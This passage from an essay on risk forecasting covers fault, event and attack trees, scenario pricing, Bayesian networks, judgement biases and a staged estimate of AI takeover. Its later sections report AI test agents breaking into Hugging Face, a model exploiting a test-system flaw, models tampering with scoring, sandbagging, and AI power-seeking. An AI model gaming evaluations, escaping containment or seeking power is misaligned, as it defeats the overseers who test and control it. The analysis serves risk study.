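| Stolen credentials | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3% |
| Deceived approver | 0.20 | 0.25 | 5% |

If the routes are independent, the chance that neither works is 0.97 × 0.95, or 92.15%, so the chance that at least one works is 7.85%. They may not be independent, but the total can't be lower than 5%, which it would be if the credentials route worked only in years when the deception also worked, or higher than 8%, which it would be if the two never worked in the same year. That range is narrow enough that the managers needn't spend long working out how the routes are connected.

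Dependence between the steps within a route matters much more. If the managers had estimated the probability of each second step for attackers in general, rather than for those who had completed the first step, the credentials route could have any probability from zero to 10% and the deception route any from zero to 20%. The total could then be anywhere from zero to 30%.

The managers also suspect that they have missed some routes. If they give all the unlisted routes a combined probability of 2%, and treat these as independent of the listed ones, the total becomes 1 − 0.9215 × 0.98, or 9.7%. The 2% is the managers' judgement of how complete their list is, not a result from the tree, and experiments on incomplete fault trees suggest that people are poor at judging completeness.

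A fault tree can be useful even when its probabilities are inaccurate. Lambert's *Fault Trees for Decision Making in Systems Analysis* (1975) describes a computer program that ranks events by how much they contribute to the harm. The program can run on relative failure rates, so an engineer who knows only that valves fail three times as often as pumps can still look for the weakest part of a design.

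The firm's managers could do the same. Halving the probability of either step of the deception route would lower the total from 7.85% to 5.4%, while halving either step of the credentials route would lower it only to 6.4%. If the managers have overestimated the first step of both routes by the same factor, all these totals are too high, but the deception route is still the better one to work on.

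### Forwards from a first event

An analyst builds an event tree forwards from a first event, such as a burst pipe. The tree branches at each safeguard according to whether the safeguard works, so each path is a different accident with its own probability and damage.

Suppose the managers start from stolen credentials, which have a 30% probability. The approval check has a 90% chance of stopping the payment. If it fails, an alarm has a 70% chance of halting further transfers after the attacker has taken 10 million. If the alarm also fails, the attacker takes 100 million.

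| Path | Chance in a year | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check works | 27% | 0 | 0 |
| Check fails, alarm works | 2.1% | 10 million | 0.21 million |
| Check and alarm both fail | 0.9% | 100 million | 0.90 million |

The least likely path accounts for about four fifths of the expected loss. The managers could not have seen this in their fault tree because it represents all large thefts as a single event.

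The Reactor Safety Study used event trees to lay out the possible accidents and fault trees to estimate the probability that each safety system would fail when needed. In Lambert's outline of the calculation, a safety system might be unavailable because of broken hardware, maintenance, testing or human error. For example, a backup pump can't run while it is taken apart for inspection, even if nothing is broken. The managers should likewise ask how often someone switches off the alarm.

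Forecasters should also look for shared causes. Two alarms that each fail 10% of the time will fail together 1% of the time if their failures are independent. If every failure comes from a power supply they share, they will fail together 10% of the time, and the second alarm adds no protection.

### Attackers and unfamiliar systems

Attack trees, which the security engineer Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999, have the same gates as fault trees but put an attacker's goal at the top. Analysts often label each step with its cost to the attacker instead of its probability. They add the costs at an AND gate and take the lowest cost at an OR gate, because the attacker can choose between the options there.

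If the credentials route would cost an attacker 65,000 and the deception route 40,000, the theft costs 40,000. A safeguard that raises the cost of the deception route to 90,000 raises the cost of the theft only to 65,000, because the attacker would switch to the credentials route. The fault tree makes the same safeguard look more effective. Blocking the deception route completely seems to cut the risk from 7.85% to 3%, but only because the 3% leaves out attackers who would switch from deception to credentials.

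All these trees begin with something the analyst already has in mind. This is a problem for AI systems, which have so many uses that nobody has a full list of possible failures. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to make the search for failures systematic. Assessors go through a system's aspects in four groups: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do, such as sending messages or spending money), and the areas of life it could affect. They ask how each aspect could contribute to harm, alone or in combination, and then trace the routes between aspects and harms in both directions.

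Suppose the payment firm has an AI assistant that prepares payments. An assessor working forwards from that affordance might think of an outsider persuading the assistant to prepare a false payment. An assessor working backwards from a large theft would ask what the assistant would need to cause it, and might notice that the assistant is also allowed to edit the list of approved recipients. The framework covers incompetence as well as skill, so the analysis should also include a badly misread invoice.

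Assessors give their results in bands, such as "low" or "moderate", and write down their assumptions and reasons. Bands suit a subject with no failure data, but they are hard to combine, and assessors could not calculate a figure like 7.85% from them. Jackson and colleagues call the method "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto is one of those colleagues, so this is not an independent judgment. Assessors can search every category and still miss a harm that fits none of them.

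### Writing scenarios and pricing them

Someone still has to imagine a route in enough detail to judge it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes making this a regular job. (Carson Ezell is not the Ezell who defended event trees in the dispute over bioterrorism.) The paper divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those known only to God. Writing a new scenario moves a catastrophe from the third group to the second, where people can price it.

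Their model for this is an exercise in the US government's terrorism insurance programme. Officials send insurers a detailed account of an invented attack, complete with date and place, and ask how much they would have to pay out. Carpenter and colleagues want something similar for catastrophes involving AI, with a question about probability added. An agency, which could be a public body, a charity or an insurer, would run the following cycle:

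1. Writers produce a detailed scenario that ends in catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters follow real events and update their estimates for those.
4. The agency combines everything into a new estimate of the total risk.
5. It publishes the scenario and the estimate.
6. The writers start on another scenario.

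The underwriters take no part in writing the scenarios because a good story can make almost anything seem likely. Someone who has spent a month describing how thieves emptied the firm's accounts would probably overestimate the chance of it happening.

To add up the results, Carpenter and colleagues use a model from insurance called a compound Poisson process. The total loss over a period is

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N,

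where N is the number of catastrophes in the period and each Z is the loss from one of them. Catastrophes arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, and the chance of another doesn't depend on how long ago the last one occurred. The losses are independent of one another and have mean ξ and variance σ². The yearly total then has mean λξ and variance λ(σ² + ξ²). Each scenario gets its own λ and ξ, and the means simply add up.

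In the firm's event tree, a theft by the credentials route costs 37 million on average (70% of 10 million plus 30% of 100 million). At 0.03 thefts a year, the expected annual loss is 1.11 million. If a theft by the deception route costs 20 million, then at 0.05 thefts a year that route adds another 1 million. The tree's writers now add a third route, which the underwriters estimate would lead to one theft a century, with a loss of 200 million. This route raises the annual chance of a theft by only about a percentage point, but it adds 2 million to the expected annual loss, nearly doubling it.

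Carpenter and colleagues use the model to show that analysts who don't speculate will underestimate the risk. If π is the probability that such an analyst would have thought of a scenario anyway, the average shortfall is (1 − π)λξ. With π at 0.25, the firm's analyst would miss, on average, 1.5 million of the 2 million from the third route. But this shortfall is measured against the speculators' own estimate, so the result assumes that their estimate is better than none. The model allows for mistakes by the underwriters, but only if they average out to zero. Carpenter and colleagues concede that there is "no reality check" on the price of a catastrophe that has never occurred.

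Mistakes that the underwriters share would not average out. Suppose the writers produce 20 independent scenarios, each with a true chance of 0.1% a year, or about 2% altogether. If the underwriters never write down a figure below 0.5%, they will put the total at about 9.5% or more, and every new scenario will make the error larger. Their total would be at least 7.5 percentage points too high, while an analyst who ignored all 20 scenarios would be only 2 points too low. Carpenter and colleagues say that even a biased selection of scenarios improves on no speculation as long as new ones keep coming, but this is true only if the probabilities are roughly right. They do consider nervous underwriters who overestimate the probability of one frightening scenario, and find that this mistake is most likely to cause a false alarm in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute it.

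There is some reason to trust underwriters' estimates of the size of a loss. Insurers know which buildings and workers they cover, so they can work out what a hypothetical attack would cost them, which is their main task in the terrorism exercise. Probability is harder to estimate, because a hypothetical catastrophe produces no claims that they could use to correct their mistakes.

Detail makes a scenario's losses easier to estimate but its probability harder to state. An attack on an exact date at an exact address has almost no chance of happening, so the underwriters must be pricing a wider class of similar attacks. They choose how wide to make that class, which is the reference class problem again. Unless someone defines where each class ends, two scenarios may cover the same theft and the agency will count it twice.

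The proposal has other weaknesses, several of which Carpenter and colleagues point out. Attacks may cluster after somebody discovers a new method, which would violate the Poisson assumption. Criminals could read the published scenarios, and an AI system trying to cause harm might avoid whatever people had prepared for. Keeping some scenarios secret would help with both problems, but fewer people could then check them. Each round reduces the residual, but the underwriters never estimate how much is left.

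### Scenarios or networks

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts to compare two ways of organising estimates of AI misuse. Their paper recommends using more than one approach, perhaps partly because developers of both helped to write it.

In scenario-based estimation, analysts choose a few representative attacks, each with a particular kind of attacker, target and method. For each attack, they estimate the number of attempts a year, the chance that an attacker completes the steps, and the damage. They start with historical data where they can, then ask experts how much an AI system with a given test score would change each number. The experts give ranges, and a Monte Carlo simulation draws a value from each range thousands of times to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

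A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Each item has a table giving its probability for each combination of its direct causes. Suppose the firm's managers discover that their 10% estimate for passing the approval check was an average over all attackers. They also realise that skilled attackers are better at both steps, and think there is a 20% chance that next year's attacker is skilled.

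| | Skilled attacker | Ordinary attacker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steals credentials | 70% | 20% | 30% |
| Can pass the check | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| Does both | 21% | 1% | 5% |

The averages for the two steps are still the managers' 30% and 10%, but the probability of the route has risen from 3% to 5%. A network can also be used to update probabilities as evidence comes in. If the firm learns that someone has stolen credentials, the chance that the attacker is skilled rises from 20% to 47%, and the chance of passing the check rises from 10% to 17%.

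The tables are difficult to fill in. An item with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities and one with ten needs 1,024, and for a new kind of attack nearly all of them would have to come from experts. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders reacting to each other. Most current models of AI risk avoid this difficulty by assuming that their inputs are independent. Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others.

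People at the workshop disagreed about who should supply the probabilities. Specialists who also understand AI are scarce, and nobody knows whether superforecasters can judge a single technical step. Some researchers have asked language models to act as experts. This is cheap, but it is circular when the danger being estimated comes from language models.

Which approach is better depends partly on the decision. The scenario approach seems better for a firm deciding which step to block, and a network seems better for a regulator deciding whether a risk has crossed a threshold. Workshop participants expected the field to need several models, and Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement among models about which safeguard works best may matter more than agreement about the damage. That seems right, but models that rely on the same few experts will tend to agree whether or not the experts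 are correct. Jackson and colleagues also suggest that many current estimates are in effect lower bounds, since any set of scenarios leaves some out. This holds only if the listed scenarios are not given probabilities that are too high.

Neither approach can be tested against a record of the catastrophes it is meant to predict. Jackson and colleagues propose checking the parts that can be checked. A randomised trial can test the estimate for a single step, and sensitivity analysis, which varies one input at a time, shows which estimates affect the total most. Doubling the firm's residual from 2% to 4% raises the total from 9.7% to 11.5%, while doubling the chance that an attacker deceives an approver raises it to 14.4%. The managers would learn where better evidence is worth paying for, but not whether they had drawn the right tree.

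These questions have become more pressing with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It calls on signatories that develop the most advanced models to do both risk modelling and risk estimation for systemic risks, using "state of the art" methods. According to Jackson and colleagues, the code doesn't define the phrase and experts haven't agreed on what it should mean. A developer could reasonably argue that scenarios, a Bayesian network or an adapted fault tree would qualify.

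### From a test result to a yearly risk

AI companies test whether their models can help with biological tasks that terrorists might misuse, but a test score says nothing direct about how many more attacks to expect. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tries to fill the gap for one scenario. Luca Righetti works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. His scenario is an attack by one person, or a group of up to five, that causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. The model multiplies six quantities:

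- the number of people with the relevant education and enough money;
- the share who could do the laboratory work;
- the share of those who could also manage the rest without anyone stopping them;
- the share who would try in a given year;
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic;
- the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti estimates the first four separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with science degrees, and everyone else. He then supposes that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to do the laboratory work in a randomised trial, and that a panel of experts judges that the plans it helps to write are satisfactory. The table shows his estimates assuming no new safeguards, and the medians from six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed his work. The figures in brackets are 90% ranges.

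| | Without such AI | With such AI |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out the attack (Righetti) | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Annual chance of an epidemic (Righetti) | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic (reviewers) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year (Righetti) | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Expected deaths a year (reviewers) | 2,000 | 8,000 |

In Righetti's model, the number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that he considers much less likely to try. He also assumes that the attempt rate in those groups doubles once such AI exists. Without that doubling, the estimate with AI would be about 40% lower, going by the rounded figures in his summary. A large part of the increase therefore depends on a judgement about motives, which tests of an AI system's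 biological skill could not check.

Righetti rates the evidence as good for the number of people, which he can estimate from education statistics, and for deaths, where there is a long record of natural pandemics. He rates it as poor for laboratory success, the attempt rate and the chance that an attack spreads. The experts he interviewed disagreed strongly about how many people could do the laboratory work.

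To estimate how long attackers would keep trying, Righetti looked at past terrorist plots and a survey of forecasters, and used studies of diets and gym membership as a rough check. He settled on a rule that about half of those still trying give up each time the months of effort double. This is an ingenious use of reference classes, but gym membership is weak evidence of how long terrorists persist.

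One advantage of the laboratory threshold is that a trial can test it. In the Active Site experiment, novices who used language models from summer 2025 did no better on the core tasks than novices who used the internet alone. If the trial's participants and tasks are comparable with Righetti's, those models would fall well short of his extra 10%.

The reviewers agreed with Righetti more about the effect of AI than about the level of risk. AI multiplied the risk by about six in their estimates and seven in his. But they had read his analysis before giving their own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eleven independent estimates would have been. The ranges are very wide. Righetti's runs from 0.15% to 13% with AI, and the probability for next year is again the average over the range, not the middle. If the distribution is roughly lognormal (a skewed curve with a long upper tail),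 the average is between 2% and 3%, compared with his central estimate of 1%.

Small differences between such estimates could still affect policy. Righetti's estimate of 12,000 extra expected deaths a year is equivalent to about $100 billion of damage, which on his reading meets the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's safety framework. The reviewers' medians imply 6,000 extra deaths, or about $50 billion at the same value per death, which does not meet that definition.

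## How do lists of causal routes mislead?

The payment firm's managers gave 2% to all the theft routes they had not listed. Psychologists have studied guesses like this since the 1970s and found that people usually guess too low. They have also found that a risk can look larger simply because someone has described it in more detail.

### The branches nobody drew

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested the first problem with a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start and estimated how many delays each branch had caused. Some saw a pruned tree with three of the named branches missing. Their instructions warned that the categories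 shown probably did not cover every possibility.

Anyone whose answers did not depend on the drawing would have moved the whole share of the missing branches into "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average answers:

| Group | People | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share if nothing were lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
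| Students | 93 | None | 7.8% | |
| Students | 29 | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | 26 | Battery, fuel, other engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | 13 | None | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics | 16 | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

When the starting, ignition and mischief branches were removed, the students assigned most of those branches' share to the remaining ones. Their estimate for the battery rose from 26% to 43%.

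The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, because mechanics who saw the full tree assigned 38 points to the branches missing from the pruned tree, and those who saw the pruned tree added about 16 of those points to "all other problems". Students added only 6 of 39. Experience probably helps, although these groups are small and even the mechanics failed to account for more than half of what was missing.

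The last column of the table comes from the people who saw the full tree, not from breakdown records, so we can't tell from the experiment which tree gave the more accurate answers. But in a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures of all kinds to be less likely. This result is more worrying for risk analysts, because they usually have to report the total.

Participants might have reasonably trusted whoever drew the tree to include the main causes, or counted some of the missing faults under a remaining branch. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested both explanations against a third, availability, meaning that people give little weight to causes that don't come to mind. They concluded that availability was the most general threat.

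If the firm's managers underestimate unlisted routes as much as the mechanics did, their 2% estimate covers only about 40% of the true risk from those routes. That risk would then be about 5%, and the total risk would be 12.5% instead of 9.7%. This correction is rough, since the mechanics were judging car faults rather than thefts, but it gives some idea of the likely size of the error.

A second team can help find missing routes by writing its own list without seeing the first. Studying the first list for longer is unlikely to help much. Suppose one team finds 8 routes, the other finds 10, and 5 appear on both lists. The second team found 5 of the first team's 8 routes, so we might guess that it finds about five eighths of all routes. Its 10 routes would then imply a total of about 16. The two teams have found 13 between them, which leaves about 3 that neither has listed. Ecologists use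 the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. The estimate is probably too low here, because both teams will find the obvious routes and may miss the same unusual ones.

Slovic and colleagues collected examples of what experts tend to leave out. Operators misread the controls at the Three Mile Island reactor. Levees made floods rarer but encouraged people to build on flood plains, so average yearly losses rose. In both cases, the analysis left out how people would behave around the equipment. The firm's managers might ask whether staff will check payments less carefully once they know an alarm exists.

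### Multiplying the wrong numbers

A complete list can still give too low a total if the analyst uses the wrong probability for a later step. In the credentials route, an attacker has a 30% chance of stealing an employee's credentials and then a 10% chance of getting a payment past the approval check. Suppose a manager finds that 2% of past false payment requests succeeded. Most of those requests came from outsiders with no credentials, so the 2% does not apply to an attacker who has stolen them. Using it would lower the route's probability from 3% to 0.6%.

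Analysts can make the same mistake with safety equipment. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged all five of the reactor's emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together. An analyst who assumed these systems would fail independently would have greatly underestimated the chance of losing all five.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and human reasoning, calls a broader version of this error the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is a 2015 article by the election forecaster Nate Silver, who split Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him a 50% chance at each. That made his overall chance about 2%, and he won the nomination. Yudkowsky's central objection, quoted in the blogger Jeff Kaufman's reply *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that a forecaster estimating a later stage has to "assume that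 the world was such that every prior stage went through". A candidate who has survived five stages is stronger than he looked at the start. With rising chances of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, the answer would have been about 14%.

Yudkowsky also complains that people are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%, so every extra step lowers the product. Someone who never goes above 90% can't give more than 35% to a ten-step argument, however strong it is. He adds that people treat a step as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on LessWrong, generalises from problems like these and claims that estimating the probability of something like an AI takeover in stages gives answers that are systematically too low. Its author was 75% confident that the post was largely correct.

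These are good warnings, but the evidence for a systematic bias is weak. Trump's nomination is one case, and people remember it because the forecast failed. Sixteen other well-known Republicans ran that year, and a low staged estimate would have looked sensible for each of them. Stage estimates can also be too high. The median forecast for novices with AI in the Active Site laboratory trial was about five times too high, and an analyst who used it as one step in a route would have overestimated the probability of the whole route by the same factor.

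The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2022 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is probably the best-known attempt to do this carefully. He split the route to an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and made each probability conditional on the earlier steps. In outline, they were that:

- building powerful AI agents becomes possible (65%);
- people have strong incentives to build them (80%);
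- safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive (40%);
- some unsafe systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65%);
- this ends with humanity permanently losing control (40%);
- the loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%, though he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Writing the steps as conditional probabilities addresses Yudkowsky's first complaint, at least if the author really imagines each earlier step coming true, but it doesn't address the other two. A critic can still say that 40% is too cautious an answer to the third question, or that the six steps leave out other routes to catastrophe.

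But the critic has to say which number is wrong, and this is the best argument for decomposition. Someone who thinks both 40% figures should be 80% will get about 21%, and the two people then know what they disagree about. Reviewers of Carlsmith's report who filled in their own numbers got totals from well under 1% to more than 75%, so splitting the question into steps did not settle it. But if they had given only their totals, nobody could have seen whether they disagreed about the technology or about how people would respond to it.

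The managers can quickly check an estimate by estimating the same risk with fewer steps. If they get 3% from a six-step version of a route and 10% from a two-step version, at least one estimate is wrong, and they should look for a step where they forgot to condition on the earlier ones. They can also list everything that would have to happen for the theft to fail. With that list, avoiding extreme probabilities pushes the estimated risk of theft up instead of down.

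Some trees produce extremely small probabilities, and people are bad at judging when such confidence is justified. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which 66 people picked the more common of two causes of death and gave odds that they were right. They were right 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and 90% of the time when they gave odds of a million to 1 or more. A second group that was given a lecture on probability and calibration did only slightly better.

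The analyst should therefore allow for the tree being wrong. Suppose the tree puts the chance of a theft at 0.01%, but the managers think there is a 5% chance that it leaves out something important, in which case the true risk is 2%. The overall probability is 0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 2%, or about 0.11%. Nearly all of this comes from the possibility that the tree is wrong, so refining the numbers inside it would be a waste of time.

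### When detail makes a risk look larger

Ask someone how likely a person is to die of "natural causes", and then ask someone else about "heart disease, cancer or any other natural cause". The second question covers exactly the same deaths, but people tend to give it a higher probability. In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this by proposing that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If s(A) is the support for one description and s(B) the support for the alternative, the judged probability of A is

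s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Unpacking a description, which means listing some of the possibilities it covers, generally raises its support. Suppose a manager's support is 1 for "a large theft next year" and 9 for "no large theft", which gives a 10% chance of theft. A colleague with no new information about thieves lists three kinds of theft, and the manager's support for theft rises to 1.5, which raises the judged probability to 1.5/10.5, or 14%. If the colleague had instead listed reasons a theft might not happen (nobody tries, the check works, someone notices in time), support for "no large theft" might have risen to 15, and the judged probability would have fallen to about 6%.

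Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the same effect in doctors as in the car experiment. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors gave probabilities to two named diagnoses and "none of the above", which got 50%. The other half saw three more diagnoses on the list. These three and "none of the above" together got 69%, although they covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list. People who see a short list give too little probability to what is missing and too much to what is listed, so they can underestimate a total risk or overestimate a listed route.

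Lists can inflate probabilities even when nobody has forgotten anything. The same study gave 52 doctors in Tel Aviv the case of a man with a heart attack, and asked each of them for the probability of just one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
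| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the probabilities should total 100%. The doctors can hardly have overlooked that the man might live for a different length of time. Each seems to have given extra weight to the outcome the researchers spelled out. When other participants judged only whether he would survive his hospital stay or die during it, the two averages were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%.

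In another experiment, the length of a list affected a decision. Medical students read about a patient with a fever and a headache. When the description mentioned five possible diagnoses, 32% recommended a brain scan, compared with 20% when it mentioned only sinusitis.

*Expert Political Judgment* (Tetlock, 2005) reports a similar effect among political experts. Tetlock had specialists consider many detailed ways that events in Canada and Japan might unfold, an exercise scenario planners recommend for opening closed minds. Afterwards, the specialists' probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than one. The effect was strongest in the people Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and were usually the better forecasters. They could see how each story might come true, and judged too many of them too likely.

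A vivid story can have the same effect as a detailed one. Slovic and colleagues report that people guessed botulism killed 183 Americans a year when it killed about 2, and that tornadoes killed 564 when they killed about 99. They guessed that diabetes killed about 1,500 when it killed nearly 39,000. Discussing a risk can make it more vivid. Some leading biologists came to regret raising the hypothetical dangers of genetic engineering in the 1970s, because speculation grew until people seemed to forget that the dangers were hypothetical.

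When exactly one of the possibilities must happen, forecasters can rescale their probabilities to add up to 100%. Dividing each of the Tel Aviv figures by 1.64 would do this, although it assumes that every outcome was inflated by the same factor. The error is much harder to notice in a list of theft routes, because their probabilities don't have to add up to a known total. If the managers' estimates came to 16% when they should have come to 10%, they couldn't detect the error by adding them up. They can avoid some of this error by estimating the total probability of theft first, then dividing it among the routes by asking questions such as "if there is a theft, how likely is it to be by this route?"

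Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at the same level of detail, so the managers should not compare five carefully described thefts with a single line that reads "nothing happens". *Support Theory* suggests judging frequencies instead of probabilities, because the inflation is smaller when people do. The managers could ask how many of 1,000 similar firms would lose money this way in a year.

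Support theory has exceptions. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found that even the judged probabilities of two complementary possibilities can add up to more or less than one, which the theory does not allow. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found in 2004 that unpacking an event into unusual examples can lower its judged probability. A list of far-fetched thefts could therefore worry the managers less than no list at all. It's safer to assume that a list's contents affect the estimate than that a longer list always raises it.

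### What was on record before September 2001

After a surprising attack, people often discover that somebody had predicted it. The September 2001 attacks are the most famous case. In its 2004 report, the 9/11 Commission, which investigated them for the US government, described several earlier signs that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons. Hijackers who seized an Air France plane in 1994 may have intended to crash it in Paris. In 1995, a man under arrest in the Philippines told police that he and an accomplice had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In 1998, American intelligence agencies received a report of a plan to fly a plane full of explosives from abroad into the World Trade Center. A bestselling thriller had even ended with an airliner hitting the Capitol.

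Some officials did judge how likely this was, but in words rather than numbers. The Federal Aviation Administration thought the 1998 plot highly unlikely. In 1999 its security office assessed suicide hijackings in general as a last resort, because a dead hijacker can't bargain for the release of prisoners. That was a sensible inference from past hijackings, in which the hijackers had usually wanted to bargain, but it failed because this group wanted something else.

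The same officials were reading about truck bombs, attacks on embassies and ships, ordinary hijackings, and plots involving chemical, biological or nuclear material. Most of the warnings in the summer of 2001 pointed to targets overseas. The Commission's report picks out the warnings that resembled what happened but does not count the methods that appeared in warnings and were never used. Without that count, we can't tell whether the officials missed an unusually strong signal or one weak signal among hundreds.

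The matching warnings also look more like the attacks now than they would have at the time. The 1998 report described a plane arriving from abroad with explosives on board. The 2001 attackers trained as pilots and hijacked domestic passenger flights. If "aircraft as weapons" counts as a correct prediction, that is because people chose the description after the event.

The Commission's better criticism, which doesn't depend on anyone having guessed the plot, was that the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had never analysed how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon. Such an analysis would have shown that they needed someone able to fly a large jet, which would have given investigators something to look for. In July 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix warned his superiors about extremists attending flight schools, but he did not connect this with suicide hijackings. Many harmless people also learn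 to fly, so watching for people learning to fly large jets would have raised false alarms too. Still, investigators can act more easily on a particular step in a plot than on a general sense of danger.

### What was on record before July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

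Much of this had precedents. OpenAI's 2024 report on its o1 model described a hacking test that was broken when the model began it. The model found a flaw in the surrounding test system and used it to get the answer. In 2025, METR described several leading models that had cheated on tests by tampering with the scoring. So there was public evidence that a model might attack a test instead of doing the task, and that the system meant to contain the model might have security flaws.

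OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework also listed risks. It tracked three dangerous kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It named five more areas for research: long-range autonomy, undermining safeguards, autonomous replication, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), and nuclear and radiological risk. The framework can look prescient in hindsight because its categories are so broad. A reader could match the break-in to cybersecurity, autonomy or undermining safeguards, but could match a great many other incidents to them equally well.

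None of these documents gave a probability that a model under test would break into another company. The o1 and METR reports described past events, and the framework set out which abilities would require stronger safeguards. A forecaster in early 2026 could have started from the known cases of models escaping the limits of a test, but would also have needed the number of tests that ran without trouble, which developers rarely publish. The forecaster would then have had to judge how likely an escape was to reach another company's systems, which the earlier cases could not show.

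The warning for 2026 was nevertheless better than the one for 2001 in one respect. The o1 incident was a small example of the same behaviour in the same kind of setting, whereas the FAA had mostly seen hijackers who wanted to bargain. After 2024, forecasters could reasonably have raised the probability of a more serious escape, but they would have had too little evidence to conclude that Hugging Face was the likely victim.

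### Counting the entries that never happened

A list of attack methods is sure to include the next one if it is long enough. Suppose one list names 200 methods and has a 90% chance of including the next one, while another names 5 and has a 40% chance. The long list will look better after nearly every attack, but each of its entries has, on average, only a 0.45% chance of being the next method, compared with 8% for the short list. A guard who can prepare for only five methods should prefer the short list, even though it will probably miss the next attack.

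This is another form of the trade-off between hits and false alarms, and the false alarms are easy to overlook in hindsight. After an attack, journalists and investigators search the archives for people who predicted it, and they usually find some. They don't examine the 199 methods that weren't used. A long enough list will contain some successes even if it is drawn up at random, so one success is very little evidence of its author's skill.

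To earn credit for foresight, the firm's managers would have to write down every entry in advance, with a date, a probability and a definition precise enough to settle whether it happened. They could then compare the number of attacks they predicted with the number that occurred. A list of 200 entries at 1% a year each predicts about two attacks a year, or twenty in a decade. If only one occurs in that decade, the probabilities were almost certainly much too high, even if that attack was on the list. If three occur and none was listed, the managers underestimated the risk of attacks outside the list. This check could take ten years, and the thieves may have changed their methods by then.

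## How can one tell whether past patterns still hold?

The payment firm's managers can judge whether the old record still applies without waiting ten years. They can start by asking why large thefts were rare and whether that reason still holds.

### Checks that need no new data

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) set two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The expert's environment must be regular enough to contain reliable warning signs, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those signs from quick, clear feedback. Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because if public information predicted a share's price, buyers would already have moved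 the price.

Kahneman and Klein were writing about hunches, but base rates depend on similar conditions. The stable-structure assumption requires regularity, and forecasters need feedback to notice when it has failed. Rare events can meet these conditions. Few borrowers default, but lenders have many similar loans and learn what happened to each one, and formulas have largely replaced loan officers' judgement. Theft by a new kind of attacker fails two of Kahneman and Klein's requirements for such a formula: a body of similar cases and "a low likelihood that changing conditions will render the algorithm obsolete".

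People can feel confident even when past patterns no longer hold. Experienced firefighters have had no chance to learn how a skyscraper behaves when its supports have lost their heat shielding, but they may feel as sure as they would in an ordinary fire. The managers therefore need questions whose answers don't depend on how certain anyone feels.

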